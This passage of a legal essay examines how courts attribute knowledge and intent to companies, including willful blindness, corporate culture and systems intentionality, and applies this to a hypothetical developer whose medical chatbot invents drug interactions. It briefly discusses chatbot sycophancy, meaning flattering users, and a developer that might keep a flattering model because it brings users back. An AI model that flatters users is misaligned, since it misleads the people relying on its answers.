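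When and why the developer isolated its evaluators would matter. If they had always worked in a separate building because they handled sensitive data, their isolation would prove little. If an executive moved them there and cut off their access to the marketing team a week after the evaluators reported the 2% figure, a jury could infer that he wanted to keep the figure from spreading.

### Flagrant organizational indifference

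In *Bank of New England*, a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge told jurors to decide whether the bank, as an organization, had consciously avoided learning about and observing the reporting rules. Prosecutors had to show that its failure to file resulted from "some flagrant organizational indifference".

She also told jurors what evidence to weigh. That instruction would easily apply to a developer with a hypothetical duty to report an error rate above 1%.

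| Evidence about the bank | The equivalent at the developer |
|---|---|
| Its efforts to inform employees of the law | Whether anyone told the evaluators about the 1% threshold |
| Its efforts to check that they complied | Whether anyone compared test results with the reports the company filed |
| Its response to information it received | What managers did after an evaluator warned them about the 2% figure |
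| Its policies, and how it carried them out | Whether the company ran the accuracy tests that its own release policy required |

A written policy can count against a company that doesn't follow it. A developer that promises to test medical accuracy before every release, then skips the test for three releases in a row, may look more indifferent than one that never made the promise.

The last withdrawal in the case was on July 31, 1984, and some of the information the judge mentioned reached the bank after that. On August 7, law enforcement officers told the branch manager and head teller that the withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had about a week to report the last one on time, but it filed nothing until the following May. The First Circuit held that jurors could use this later conduct as evidence of the bank's earlier state of mind. A developer's conduct in the weeks after someone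 confirms an error could similarly be used as evidence for or against it.

The appeals court approved the indifference instruction because the Supreme Court had accepted that willfulness under federal regulatory statutes can mean disregard for a statute and indifference to its requirements. That reasoning doesn't apply to a claim that requires knowledge, particularly since the Supreme Court rejected deliberate indifference as a substitute for knowledge in *Global-Tech*. Indifference could still help a customer who sues the developer for fraud in a court that accepts recklessness, if the indifferent person also approved the advertisement.

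### What the speaker actually believed

Ignorance is a weaker defense for companies that do business with the US government because the False Claims Act (U.S. Code, *False claims*) counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge.

In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court explained whose beliefs matter under the Act. Two pharmacy companies, SuperValu and Safeway, had to report their "usual and customary" drug prices when they billed the public health insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid. Both offered many customers discounts to compete with Walmart but reported their higher retail prices. The whistleblowers who sued had evidence that Safeway charged $10 for a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug in 94% of its cash sales, while reporting prices as high as $108.

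The companies won in the lower courts because a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" to mean the retail price. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. It held that if the companies believed their claims were false when they submitted them, it was no defense that someone else might have made an honest mistake.

The Supreme Court described deliberate ignorance as being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps to check it. Reckless disregard means submitting a claim despite knowing of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is false. This version of deliberate ignorance is easier to prove than the one in *Global-Tech*, which requires a high probability rather than a substantial risk. ArentFox Schiff's *Supreme Court Again Tightens FCA Intent, But Tricky Questions Linger* notes that the Court gave little guidance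 on how to tell whether a defendant recklessly disregarded a risk.

The focus on actual belief can hurt or help a developer selling its chatbot to a federal hospital. If the sales director thought it was false to call the chatbot "reliable", the company couldn't defend itself by arguing that a reasonable person might use the word for a product with a 2% error rate. If she sincerely thought the word fit a product with that error rate, her belief would be a defense, though jurors would have to find it credible.

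At the 2025 trial, SuperValu's executives testified that they had believed price matching didn't affect their usual prices. But their own emails had called the approach "stealthy" and warned that treating it as routine would "affect the integrity" of the prices they reported. The jury found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims, and the Central District of Illinois upheld that finding in *United States of America et al v. Supervalu Inc et al* (2025). SuperValu still won because the jury did not find that the claims had caused the government any loss. Both sides appealed to the Seventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported SuperValu in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Chamber of Commerce of the United States*.

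### Five ways to avoid a test result

A developer can stay ignorant of its model's errors in several ways, and most of them have ordinary business explanations.

| Conduct | What a claimant would have to prove for willful blindness | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Canceling an evaluation | The person who canceled it thought a bad result highly probable and wanted to avoid it | The test was too expensive or didn't resemble real use |
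| Leaving a known failure unmeasured | Someone thought it highly probable that the failure was common enough to make the company's claims false, and took steps to prevent measurement | No valid test existed, or other risks seemed more urgent |
| Limiting who sees results | The person who set the limits, or who benefited from them, expected bad results and wanted not to receive them | The results contained trade secrets or users' private data |
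| Telling staff not to write things down | A manager expected bad news and gave the instruction so that it would not reach him | Lawyers wanted to prevent careless speculation in emails |
| Shipping before tests finish | The person who approved the release thought the remaining results would very probably be bad and released early to avoid them | The unfinished tests covered problems that looked unlikely |

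In every case, the claimant must also connect the willfully blind person to the wrong. An evaluator who cancels a test to avoid bad news has not committed fraud if he plays no part in what the company tells customers.

Canceling a planned test is easier to challenge than never planning one, because a cancellation has a date and usually a person who made the decision, while leaving a failure unmeasured may involve no act. A claimant would therefore look for a moment when someone proposed a test and a manager refused.

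An instruction not to write things down often shows that the person giving it had actual knowledge, rather than willful blindness. One Safeway document told employees to match Walmart's prices but not to "put any of this in writing to stores", because officially the company did not match. Whoever wrote that already knew about the practice. At an AI developer, a manager who says "call me, don't email me" about the error rate may likewise have heard enough to have actual knowledge. The instruction could also keep the information from colleagues who approve advertisements, but they would be willfully blind only if they had helped to keep themselves uninformed.

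Releasing the model early fits recklessness better than deliberate ignorance. A claimant would have to prove only that the executive was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the company's claims were false and approved them anyway, not that she released the model to avoid the test results. If she believed that the remaining tests were a formality, she was at most negligent.

### Telling an excuse from a reason

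Companies rarely admit to deliberate ignorance, so courts compare a company's explanation with what its people wrote and did at the time. A reason recorded before anyone suspected a problem is more convincing than one that first appears in a lawyer's brief.

The cost of testing a chatbot's answers is easy to estimate. If a pharmacist can verify one answer in five minutes, checking a random sample of 1,000 would take about 83 hours, or two weeks of full-time work. With an error rate of 2%, the pharmacist would find about 20 invented claims, enough to conclude that the rate was probably between 1% and 3%. A developer whose chatbot gives 50,000 medical answers a day would struggle to persuade a jury that it couldn't afford this test. Its argument might be more persuasive if the test required a year of clinical follow-up with patients.

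The excuse that no valid test existed is more plausible for some failures than for others. An expert can check whether a drug interaction is real, but deciding when encouragement becomes sycophancy takes more judgment. The excuse is also weaker if a competitor already has a test, as Anthropic did for sycophancy before OpenAI's GPT-4o update. A competitor's test might not suit another company's product, but a developer would struggle to argue this if it never looked into the test.

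Competing risks are the most plausible explanation for not testing medical accuracy at a company that must also test for cyberattacks, dangerous chemistry and harm to children. A court could look at how the developer ranked these risks and whether the ranking changed suspiciously. The explanation would look invented if medical accuracy ranked near the top in January, an engineer predicted terrible results in February, and the developer dropped the test in March with no new risk to replace it. It would look true if the test had ranked ninth all along and the budget covered eight.

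Jurors would also consider whether the developer was candid with the people it asked to check its work. Sham's decision to consult a lawyer would normally have been evidence of good faith, but he withheld the fact the lawyer most needed. A developer could do the same by hiring an outside tester and steering it away from questions about drug interactions, where staff expect the chatbot to fail.

### The developer that measured and the developer that didn't

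Suppose two developers sell identical chatbots, each with a 2% rate of invented claims, and advertise them as "reliable". One developer has measured the rate, but the other has never tested for it.

At the developer that measured, the evaluators have actual knowledge, but the marketing writer still believes the advertisement. Willful blindness could supply the missing knowledge if the writer, or a manager who approved the wording, strongly suspected that the figure was bad and refused to receive it. A finished report helps the customer, because someone can be shown to have refused it. If nobody refused the report and it just never reached the marketing team, the fraud claim fails as before.

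Nobody at the developer that didn't measure the error rate knows it, so the customer must establish it independently and then prove what someone inside the company suspected. Suppose a staff pharmacist reads 50 of the chatbot's answers and finds two invented drug interactions. She proposes a full test. The head of product replies that the test would "only confirm" what they both expect and should wait until the advertisement is out. He then approves the advertisement. His reply is evidence of both the belief and the deliberate avoidance that *Global-Tech* requires, and a US court could attribute his state of mind to the company. If he had never heard from the pharmacist and had assumed that the chatbot was accurate, he would not be willfully blind.

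The developers' positions differ most when the law requires a report once a company knows its error rate exceeds 1%. The developer that measured its error rate must report, while the other need not unless someone was willfully blind or the statute also covers what the company should have known. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against testing.

Patent lawyers have long recognized a similar incentive. Stanford Law School quotes Lemley and Tangri's observation that, for a potential infringer, "ignorance is bliss". It adds that the HTC ruling may have put some companies in a Catch-22, since reading patents can give them knowledge that is used against them, and refusing to read them can look like willful blindness. A developer faces the same choice about whether to test its model, but it can use a bad result to correct its advertisement or repair the model.

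Ignorance protects a developer less when the developer makes specific claims. If the developer that never tested certifies to a federal hospital that fewer than 1% of answers contain an invented claim, the person who signs may know that no measurement supports the number. That knowledge would be strong evidence of recklessness, even if the signer never suspected that the true rate was 2%. A customer could also argue that either developer was negligent, because a careful company would probably test a medical product before calling it reliable.

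The doctrine of willful blindness therefore weakens the incentive to avoid testing but does not remove it. It covers managers who suspect a problem and then stop others from confirming it, but not those who decide against testing before they suspect anything. Lowering the standard to indifference would cover more of them, but it would also treat some honest decisions about limited testing budgets as dishonest. A statute requiring developers to test medical chatbots would address the problem more directly, because failing to test would itself break the law, regardless of what anyone at the company suspected.

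## Reading a company's intent from its systems and culture

Willful blindness still depends on what some manager suspected, but the way a company arranges its work can harm people even if no manager had a guilty thought. Some courts and scholars therefore ask what the arrangement was for. Australia has gone furthest in this direction, first with a statute on corporate culture and later with a High Court decision about a college that dropped the checks on its sales agents.

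### Australia's corporate culture provisions

Under Part 2.5 of Australia's federal Criminal Code, prosecutors who charge a company with an offense requiring intention, knowledge or recklessness must show that the company authorized or permitted the offense, at least tacitly. *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, part of the Attorney-General's Department's guide for lawyers, sets out four ways to do this. Two of them, which resemble the English directing mind test, let prosecutors rely on the board of directors or on a "high managerial agent", someone with enough responsibility that their conduct can fairly represent the company's policy. If prosecutors rely on a high managerial agent, the company can defend itself by proving that it used due diligence to prevent the conduct.

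The other two ways concern culture. Prosecutors can prove that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The Code defines culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, across the company or in the part where the offense happened. A court can consider whether an employee reasonably expected a senior manager to approve of the crime, so a company's unwritten rules can count against it even if its written policies are sound.

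The law professor Eric Colvin has argued that a company's culture alone can put it at fault, even if nobody in the company had a guilty mind. The Attorney-General's Department disagrees, partly because the Code refers to authorizing "the commission of the offence", which suggests that somebody must have committed one. The Department gives the example of a construction company that neglects safety and whose crane driver kills a colleague. The company could be guilty of manslaughter, which can be based on negligence. But if the same neglect of safety could also establish an intention to kill, nothing would distinguish manslaughter from murder. In the Department's view, only the crane driver's own state of mind can distinguish the two.

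The text favors the Department's reading, but that reading makes the culture provisions much less useful against the medical chatbot's developer. The marketing writer believed the advertisement, so there was no fraud for the company's culture to tolerate. The provisions would help if a junior writer knew about the 2% error rate and published the advertisement anyway, expecting the bosses to approve. The company could then be guilty, even though a junior writer could never be its directing mind under *Tesco*.

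The Code makes a company's fault easier to prove when the offense requires only negligence. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence* explains that a court can then add together the conduct of any number of employees, and can find the company negligent even if none of them was. Evidence of negligence can include a failure to provide adequate systems for getting information to the people who need it, and the developer fits that description well. But criminal negligence requires a great departure from reasonable care and a high risk of harm, and negligence is not enough for fraud.

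Prosecutors have hardly used the culture provisions. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Corporate Criminal Responsibility* (2020) found that prosecutions of companies were extremely rare, although it counted more than 3,100 offenses in the 25 federal statutes most relevant to corporate misconduct. A commentary on the legal publishing site JD Supra reports that the Commission knew of only one case relying on the culture provisions. One reason is that Parliament often chose other rules. According to JD Supra's *Rebalancing Criminal and Civil Regulation*, around 65% of the legislation the Commission reviewed expressly excludes Part 2.5.

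The Australian Law Reform Commission recommended a single rule under which a company is at fault if any employee, officer or agent had the required state of mind, unless the company took reasonable precautions. For most crimes, courts would again look at one person's state of mind. But the Commission also proposed a new offense for companies whose "system of conduct" or "pattern of behaviour" leads to breaches of civil penalty laws.

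### Bant's theory of systems intentionality

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, proposes in *'Systems Intentionality'* (2024) that companies manifest their states of mind through the systems, policies and practices they actually follow. In her account, a system is both evidence of a company's intention and the form that the intention takes.

Suppose a lender makes money only from late fees. Its phone staff may sincerely want to help, and whoever designed the fees may have left years ago, but the business would fail if everyone paid on time. On Bant's theory, a court could conclude that the lender intends borrowers to miss payments, without finding an employee who hopes they will.

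Under this theory, a company's intent is read from how its system operates in practice, so a rule in a staff manual matters little if everybody ignores it. What the company does after seeing the results also matters. It may be surprised by what a new system does in the first month, but that surprise is a poor excuse if it keeps the system for another year.

### The college that dropped its safeguards

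The High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) is the most important test of these ideas so far. Productivity Partners, trading as Captain Cook College, sold online diplomas, at times for A$13,000 to A$20,000. Under a federal loan scheme, the government paid the college directly, and the student owed the government the fee plus 20%. Students began to incur this debt if they were still enrolled on a "census date" two weeks into a unit, even if they had never logged in. More than 90% of enrollments came through sales agents, who earned a 20% commission when students passed their census dates.

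Some agents signed up people who didn't understand the debt or couldn't do the course, and the college had two safeguards against this. About 48 hours after someone applied, when the agent would not be there, an employee called to check that they understood the commitment. Staff also monitored new students and withdrew those who had not engaged with the course and could not be contacted before the first census date.

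On September 7, 2015, the college dropped both safeguards. Agents could now call the college themselves with the applicant beside them, and staff stopped withdrawing students who never responded. Enrollments had been falling since April, and agents had complained that the process was "convoluted and difficult". Enrollments rose soon after the changes.

| | November 1, 2014 to September 6, 2015 | September 7 to December 18, 2015 |
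|---|---|---|
| Enrollments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrollments that passed the first census date | 806 | 6,032 |
| Share of those with no login | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Share of those that did not lead to a completed course | 93.2% | 99.7% |
| Fees the college claimed and kept | A$7.4 million | A$54.2 million |

The college's managers had good reason to expect something like this. In late 2014 they had discussed an audit of an online campus that a partner firm ran without the withdrawal check. About 85% of its students had passed a census date without logging in. The college's figures from May 2015 showed that about half its recruits left before the first census date, largely because of the check. On August 18 a manager urged the chief executive, Ian Cook, to keep the check. The next day Blake Wills, chief operating officer of the college's parent company, chaired a meeting that left managers expecting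 the changes to go ahead.

They also saw the results. By November 2015, Wills knew that fewer than 20% of students were logging in by the seventh week. The college stopped enrolling students in December, after the government capped its loans, but until September 2016 it kept claiming fees for those already enrolled.

### What the High Court decided

Australia's consumer regulator sued the college for unconscionable conduct, which the country's consumer law prohibits. The law covers a system of conduct even if nobody identifies a particular victim. The college argued that it had never intended its agents to mislead anyone, and that increasing the risk that they would was not enough to make its conduct unconscionable.

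All seven judges of the High Court of Australia rejected the college's appeal. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot held that the law did not require the college to have intended misconduct to occur. They noted that bad enrollments were a known and ordinary part of the business. They accepted that intending agents to mislead people differs from intending to earn more in a business where agents often do, but said the college had taken advantage of the students either way. They agreed with the trial judge that the case would have been quite different if the college had been trying to protect students and had misjudged how.

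Wills was liable too. To be liable, he had to know the facts that made the college's conduct unconscionable, but he did not have to know that a court would call it unconscionable.

Two judges went further and found that the college intended the bad enrollments. Justice Gordon adopted Bant's account, writing that "corporations 'think' and act through systems", and inferred the college's intention from how it had dismantled its controls. Justice Edelman described a way to attribute intention to a company without first finding it in a person. If a system has the authority of the senior people who control the company, what employees or automated processes do as part of that system can count as the company's own acts.

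It is less clear how far the court as a whole accepted Bant's theory. Justice Steward agreed with Gordon's reasons for calling the conduct unconscionable. Justices Gleeson and Beech-Jones agreed with her analysis of what "unconscionable" means, and the paragraphs Beech-Jones cited include her discussion of Bant. But both adopted the reasons of Gageler and Jagot on the college's argument about intention, so four of the seven judges decided that point without needing to find any intention.

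Two days after the decision, Bant wrote in an email to other legal scholars, *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability* (2024), that Gordon's and Edelman's reasoning arguably applies across civil and criminal law. That is possible, but a criminal court that adopted the reasoning would be extending the decision. The facts were also unusually favorable to the theory, because several managers knew about the risks and Cook admitted before trial that he had been knowingly involved. As in *Bank of New England*, another leading authority on a company's state of mind, individual employees knew a great deal.

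### When a side effect becomes a purpose

One objection to Bant's theory is that companies foresee many harms they do not want. A car maker knows that some of its customers will die in crashes, but it keeps making cars. If designing a system and foreseeing its effects were enough for intent, the car maker would intend those deaths, and companies could hardly ever be merely reckless. Gordon's judgment is open to this objection because she reasoned that a court could infer that the college meant to produce the "inevitable consequence" of its system from the fact that it had designed the system and foreseen that consequence.

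Bant's reply, in the account that Gordon adopted, is that a system connects a series of steps to an end, so a court should look for what the system is designed to achieve rather than everything that happens when it runs. A car maker's system, for example, is not designed to produce crashes, because nothing in its business plan depends on them.

According to Edelman, a company intends whatever it chooses as an end or as a means to an end. Foreseeing a result, even an inevitable one, is only evidence of that choice. In his example, someone who boards a plane from London to Manchester to escape pursuers intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place they want to be. Similarly, the college chose bad enrollments as a way to make money, even though it did not want them for their own sake. Of the A$54.2 million it claimed for the later enrollments, A$46.1 million, or about 85%, was for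 students who never logged in.

This is a good answer, but a court must still decide how to describe the plan. It could describe the college's plan as "enroll more students," which sounds harmless, or as "keep the students whom our check used to remove." The second description was easy to justify because the college had run the check for months and knew whom it removed, but a similar description would be harder to justify for a company that never had a safeguard.

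### Alerts designed to sell opioids

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made software that doctors used to keep patients' records. The software also displayed alerts that suggested treatment. According to the US Justice Department, Practice Fusion asked a major opioid maker for nearly $1 million in exchange for creating an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. Drug companies that sponsored alerts could help choose the medical guidelines behind them and the criteria for when they appeared. In some cases, the sponsors drafted the wording. Practice Fusion promoted the arrangement to drug companies by describing how much their sales could grow.

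Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with two felonies, one for taking kickbacks and the other for conspiring with the opioid maker to do so. In January 2020 the company admitted to soliciting and receiving kickbacks and agreed to pay $145 million. About $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture, and the rest settled civil claims, some of which concerned other conduct. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if the company complied with a deferred prosecution agreement.

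Practice Fusion's staff stated the company's purpose in their sales pitch, so no court had to infer it from the software, but the case is still a useful comparison. The sponsor was paying for influence over doctors, since an alert that did not change prescriptions would have been worthless to it. A chatbot developer would be in a similar position if a drug company paid it to train its chatbot to recommend that company's drug while appearing neutral.

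### Rewards, release criteria and engagement targets

Most AI developers' choices are more ambiguous than Practice Fusion's. Gordon listed kinds of evidence that can reveal a company's system, including pay and promotion criteria, complaint procedures, audit results and the default settings of automated programs. A claimant against an AI developer could look at which answers the company rewards in training, which test results can block a release, and whether managers have targets for how often users return.

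The reward used to train a model is risky evidence of intent on its own. The college could predict what would happen when it stopped making a phone call, but developers are often surprised by what a model learns, as OpenAI apparently was with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. It would be wrong to infer from that update alone that OpenAI intended to flatter users. But if a developer keeps a reward after seeing its effects, it does so by choice, and its release criteria and targets can help explain why.

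A company may still be choosing to tolerate false answers rather than to use them. Suppose the example developer tests a second version of its chatbot that admits ignorance more often. False answers fall from 1,000 a day to 250, but fewer users come back, so the head of product keeps the old version, knowing this will mean 750 more false answers a day. Under Edelman's test, whether the company intends those answers depends on whether the answers themselves bring users back.

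If the second version declines 1,000 questions a day, and the old version would have invented answers to 750 of them, the old version's advantage comes mostly from making things up. The false answers then look like a means to an end, as the students who never logged in were for the college. If the second version instead declines 10,000 questions, and the old version would have answered 9,250 correctly, users are probably returning for the correct answers, and the company is tolerating the false ones as a side effect. If the developer had compared the two versions, a court could get these figures from that comparison.

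Sycophancy is more plausibly a means to a developer's ends than hallucination is. A correct answer about a drug interaction serves the developer better than an invented one, but false praise can please a user because it is false. A developer that kept a flattering model because the flattery brought people back would closely resemble the college. The public record does not show that OpenAI did this. The company withdrew the April update within days and reportedly chose the replacement for its technical abilities.

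Tolerance can still be enough for some claims. Under the approach of the four judges in *Productivity Partners* who did not need to find intention, a developer in Australia could be liable if it removed an accuracy check that it knew was protecting users, in order to earn more from them. Fraud is harder to prove, because a claimant in the United States or England, where the decision is not binding, would normally still need to identify a person who was at least reckless about the truth.

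### Asking whether the company could regulate itself

Elliott's essay *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* also focuses on systems but avoids attributing motives to them. It draws on management cybernetics, a field founded by the British academic Stafford Beer that studies how organizations regulate themselves. Researchers treat each part of an organization as a black box and study only its inputs and outputs. One part does the work, and another regulates it by discarding most of the information and responding to the rest. A thermostat works this way, reducing every temperature to "too hot" or "too cold".

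An organization has to discard information because its managers could never process all of it. This becomes a problem when a company discards something the law requires it to notice. Elliott would let jurors combine what different employees knew only when the company's internal controls were too crude for its legal duties. The combined knowledge would show that the company had the information it needed to comply, but would not count as a guilty mind.

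This approach is easiest to apply when a regulation specifies what a company must report. For broader crimes such as fraud, Elliott suggests comparing the company's controls with the best practices in its industry. A court could also consider how widespread and similar the undetected wrongs were, and how easily the company could have changed its controls to catch them.

The example developer would do badly on this test. Its chatbot makes 1,000 similar errors a day, and the company could have stopped the false advertisement by requiring an evaluator to approve it. But the same facts would be equally good evidence of negligence. Fraud law depends on distinguishing a dishonest company from a careless one, and Elliott's test does not do that. Under Bant's theory, it at least matters whether the company was relying on the falsehood.

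Elliott's approach is more convincing for the hypothetical duty to tell a regulator once users have made 100 complaints about wrong answers. Suppose the developer's software counts billing complaints but files accuracy complaints without counting them, so the developer has no way of noticing that it has passed the threshold. A court could reasonably add together the complaints that the developer's support workers received, since the developer had built a system that didn't count them.

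## Whether information held in software counts as the company's knowledge

Suppose the medical chatbot's developer fixes its complaint software, which now counts complaints about wrong answers and displays the total, 300, on a page that nobody opens. Most of the doctrines discussed so far start from something a person knew or suspected, but here the total exists only in the software. The leading case on software and states of mind arose from a contract that two trading systems made overnight without any person knowing.

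### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The dispute in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) arose on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. Quoine's own program placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders, the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which could no longer fetch outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. By April 19 few orders were left. Quoine's system calculated that two traders who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

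That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it found too few orders to calculate a price. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which the Law Gazette values at $3.7 million for an outlay of less than $15,000. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

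Quoine argued that the two traders had made a mistake and that B2C2 knew it. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side knew the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. A court can also set one aside if one side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the next morning, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge mattered.

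Four of the five judges focused on Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had written almost all of its software. The software was deterministic (it always produced the same output from the same input), so the judges traced the output to the person who had chosen it. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the fallback price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. They would also have counted anything he or anyone running the program learned before the trades.

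Boonen had added the fallback mainly so that the program would always have a price, and he had lowered it twice before settling on 10. He thought trades at that price unlikely and had not considered in any detail how they might happen. The trial judge called this opportunistic but not sinister, and B2C2 won its contract claim. The majority also held that the traders were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. That holding might have defeated much of Quoine's defense without any inquiry into Boonen's state of mind, so a later court has some room to depart from the programmer rule.

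Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, dissented and would have let Quoine undo the trades. He objected that, on the majority's approach, Quoine could win only if Boonen had known in advance that every trade at his price would result from a mistake. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if he had known what was happening. Boonen had in effect answered that question at 6:15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. The majority considered this approach artificial because the traders had chosen a system in which nobody took a last look at the terms.

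Mance relied on equity, the more flexible part of English-derived law. Lord Hodge, another senior British judge, doubted that equity could adapt to autonomous computer trading, according to the Law Gazette. Mance's test is attractive for undoing a bargain, because the losing side only gives back a windfall. It would be much harsher in a fraud case. Like the rule in *Westinghouse*, it could treat almost every invented drug interaction as a knowing lie.

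### From written rules to trained models

The programmer rule works well for software that follows written instructions. Suppose the chatbot looks up interactions in a database, and an engineer writes a fallback message, "no known interactions", for when the database is offline. The engineer chose those words and knew when they would appear. If he also knew that users would think the chatbot had checked, a court could reasonably treat his knowledge as the developer's.

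Engineers choose the data and rewards that shape the billions of numbers inside the model, but a court tracing an invented interaction back to its source will not find a line of code in which somebody decided to give that false answer.

The court's definition of "deterministic" doesn't quite capture this difference. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If the developer removed the randomness, its model would in principle meet the definition, but the engineers would know no more about what it would tell users. Boonen's state of mind mattered because he had picked the number 10. The court came closer to describing the difference when it observed that B2C2's software could not develop its own responses to changing conditions. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its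 own".

For trained models, the more useful part of *Quoine* concerns what people learn after a program starts running. A head of product who learns that the chatbot keeps inventing the same interaction, and leaves it running to profit from users' mistakes, resembles the operator whom the majority would have held responsible. The majority required knowledge only of a type of mistake, since "Programmers are not expected to be prophets". But the test it applied to Boonen was demanding, because a user who accepts an answer from a chatbot that is right 98% of the time is usually not mistaken.

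### Blaming the tool

A New York case in May 2026 concerned a simpler attempt to separate an organization from its software. In the spring of 2025, two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body within the Executive Office of the President, were deciding which National Endowment for the Humanities grants to cancel. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He requested a yes or no with a brief explanation, in under 120 characters.

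According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026), Fox never defined DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term. ChatGPT labeled grants involving a whaling museum, a Dutch colonial house in Albany and old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra as DEI. DOGE canceled more than 1,400 grants, 1,057 of them solely because of a DEI label. The canceled grants were worth more than $100 million, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

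The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's. The judge replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" and that there was no distinction between the two. DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not give an example of Fox disagreeing with ChatGPT's explanation and sparing the grant.

Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, a law firm's advice to companies, draws the general principle that a decision-maker cannot choose a tool and then avoid responsibility by blaming it. This is persuasive as a rule about whose act it was, but the judge did not treat any information inside ChatGPT as the government's knowledge. The judge did not need to, because Fox's question already contained the unlawful purpose. Fox also testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about a grant for a film on Jewish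 women's slave labor in the Holocaust. A trial court applied the First Amendment to an organization that used a model, so the ruling has little direct authority over a company that trained one.

The decision is still a useful guide to evidence. The agency's acting chairman, whose name was on the cancellation letters, did not know that DOGE had used ChatGPT. A court that examined only what he knew would have learned nothing about how the officials chose the grants. The judge found that the DOGE officials had made the real decisions. In doing so, the judge relied heavily on Fox's prompt and ChatGPT's answers, which the government had left out of the record it first produced. The closest equivalent at a chatbot's developer is the system prompt. If it included an instruction never to express doubt, a claimant could point to that wording and question the person who chose it.

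California's AB 316 added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, where the airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) explains that the bill applies to civil defendants and quotes Krell on cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

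The prohibition took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted", and defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that Californians were already responsible for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care.

AB 316 removes the autonomy defense, but it doesn't help a claimant prove a state of mind. A developer accused of fraud can still argue that nobody at the company knew the answer was false. The developer is then disputing something the claimant has to prove, not blaming the AI. Negligence cases will be harder to sort out, because a developer may argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen a particular answer. The statute allows that argument, but a claimant will say it is the autonomy defense in different words.

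### Databases as memory and algorithms as staff

Legal scholars have proposed broader rules. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Mihailis Diamantis argues that the law must sometimes treat companies as knowing the information on their servers and as intending what their automated systems decide. He adapts an idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who imagined Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries and consults without hesitation. Because he uses the notebook as other people use their memories, Clark and Chalmers consider it part of his mind.

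The unread total of 300 complaints is a good candidate for company knowledge. The developer built the software to count complaints, and its staff could see the total in seconds and would trust it. An old email in an archive that nobody searches is a weaker candidate. The facts stored in the chatbot are weaker candidates still, because the company can't look them up as Otto looks up an address. An employee could ask the chatbot whether two drugs interact, but the answer might be the same hallucination that led to the lawsuit.

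In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Diamantis proposes treating an algorithm like a company's employee only if the company exercised substantial control over it and received substantial benefits from it. The example developer clearly meets both conditions. A hospital that licenses the chatbot benefits from it too, but may have little control over how it answers.

This proposal would work well for claims that depend only on conduct. Fraud also requires a guilty mind, so a court would have to decide what the model, as the "employee", believed when it described an interaction that doesn't exist, instead of what the company's staff believed.

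In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so using AI could become a way to escape liability that depends on intention. They would instead hold AI programs to objective standards of behavior and make the people and organizations behind the programs responsible for meeting them. A court could require reasonable care, impose strict liability, or presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

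Under a duty of reasonable care, a court would ask whether the developer could have prevented more of the 1,000 invented claims a day at an acceptable cost. If the court presumed that the developer intended every foreseeable consequence, it would treat the developer as intending all 1,000, since the evaluators had measured the rate. It would then treat a developer that tolerates false answers the same as one that wants users to believe them. Reasonable care is the better standard for hallucinations, though a claimant who wins under it has proved carelessness, not fraud.

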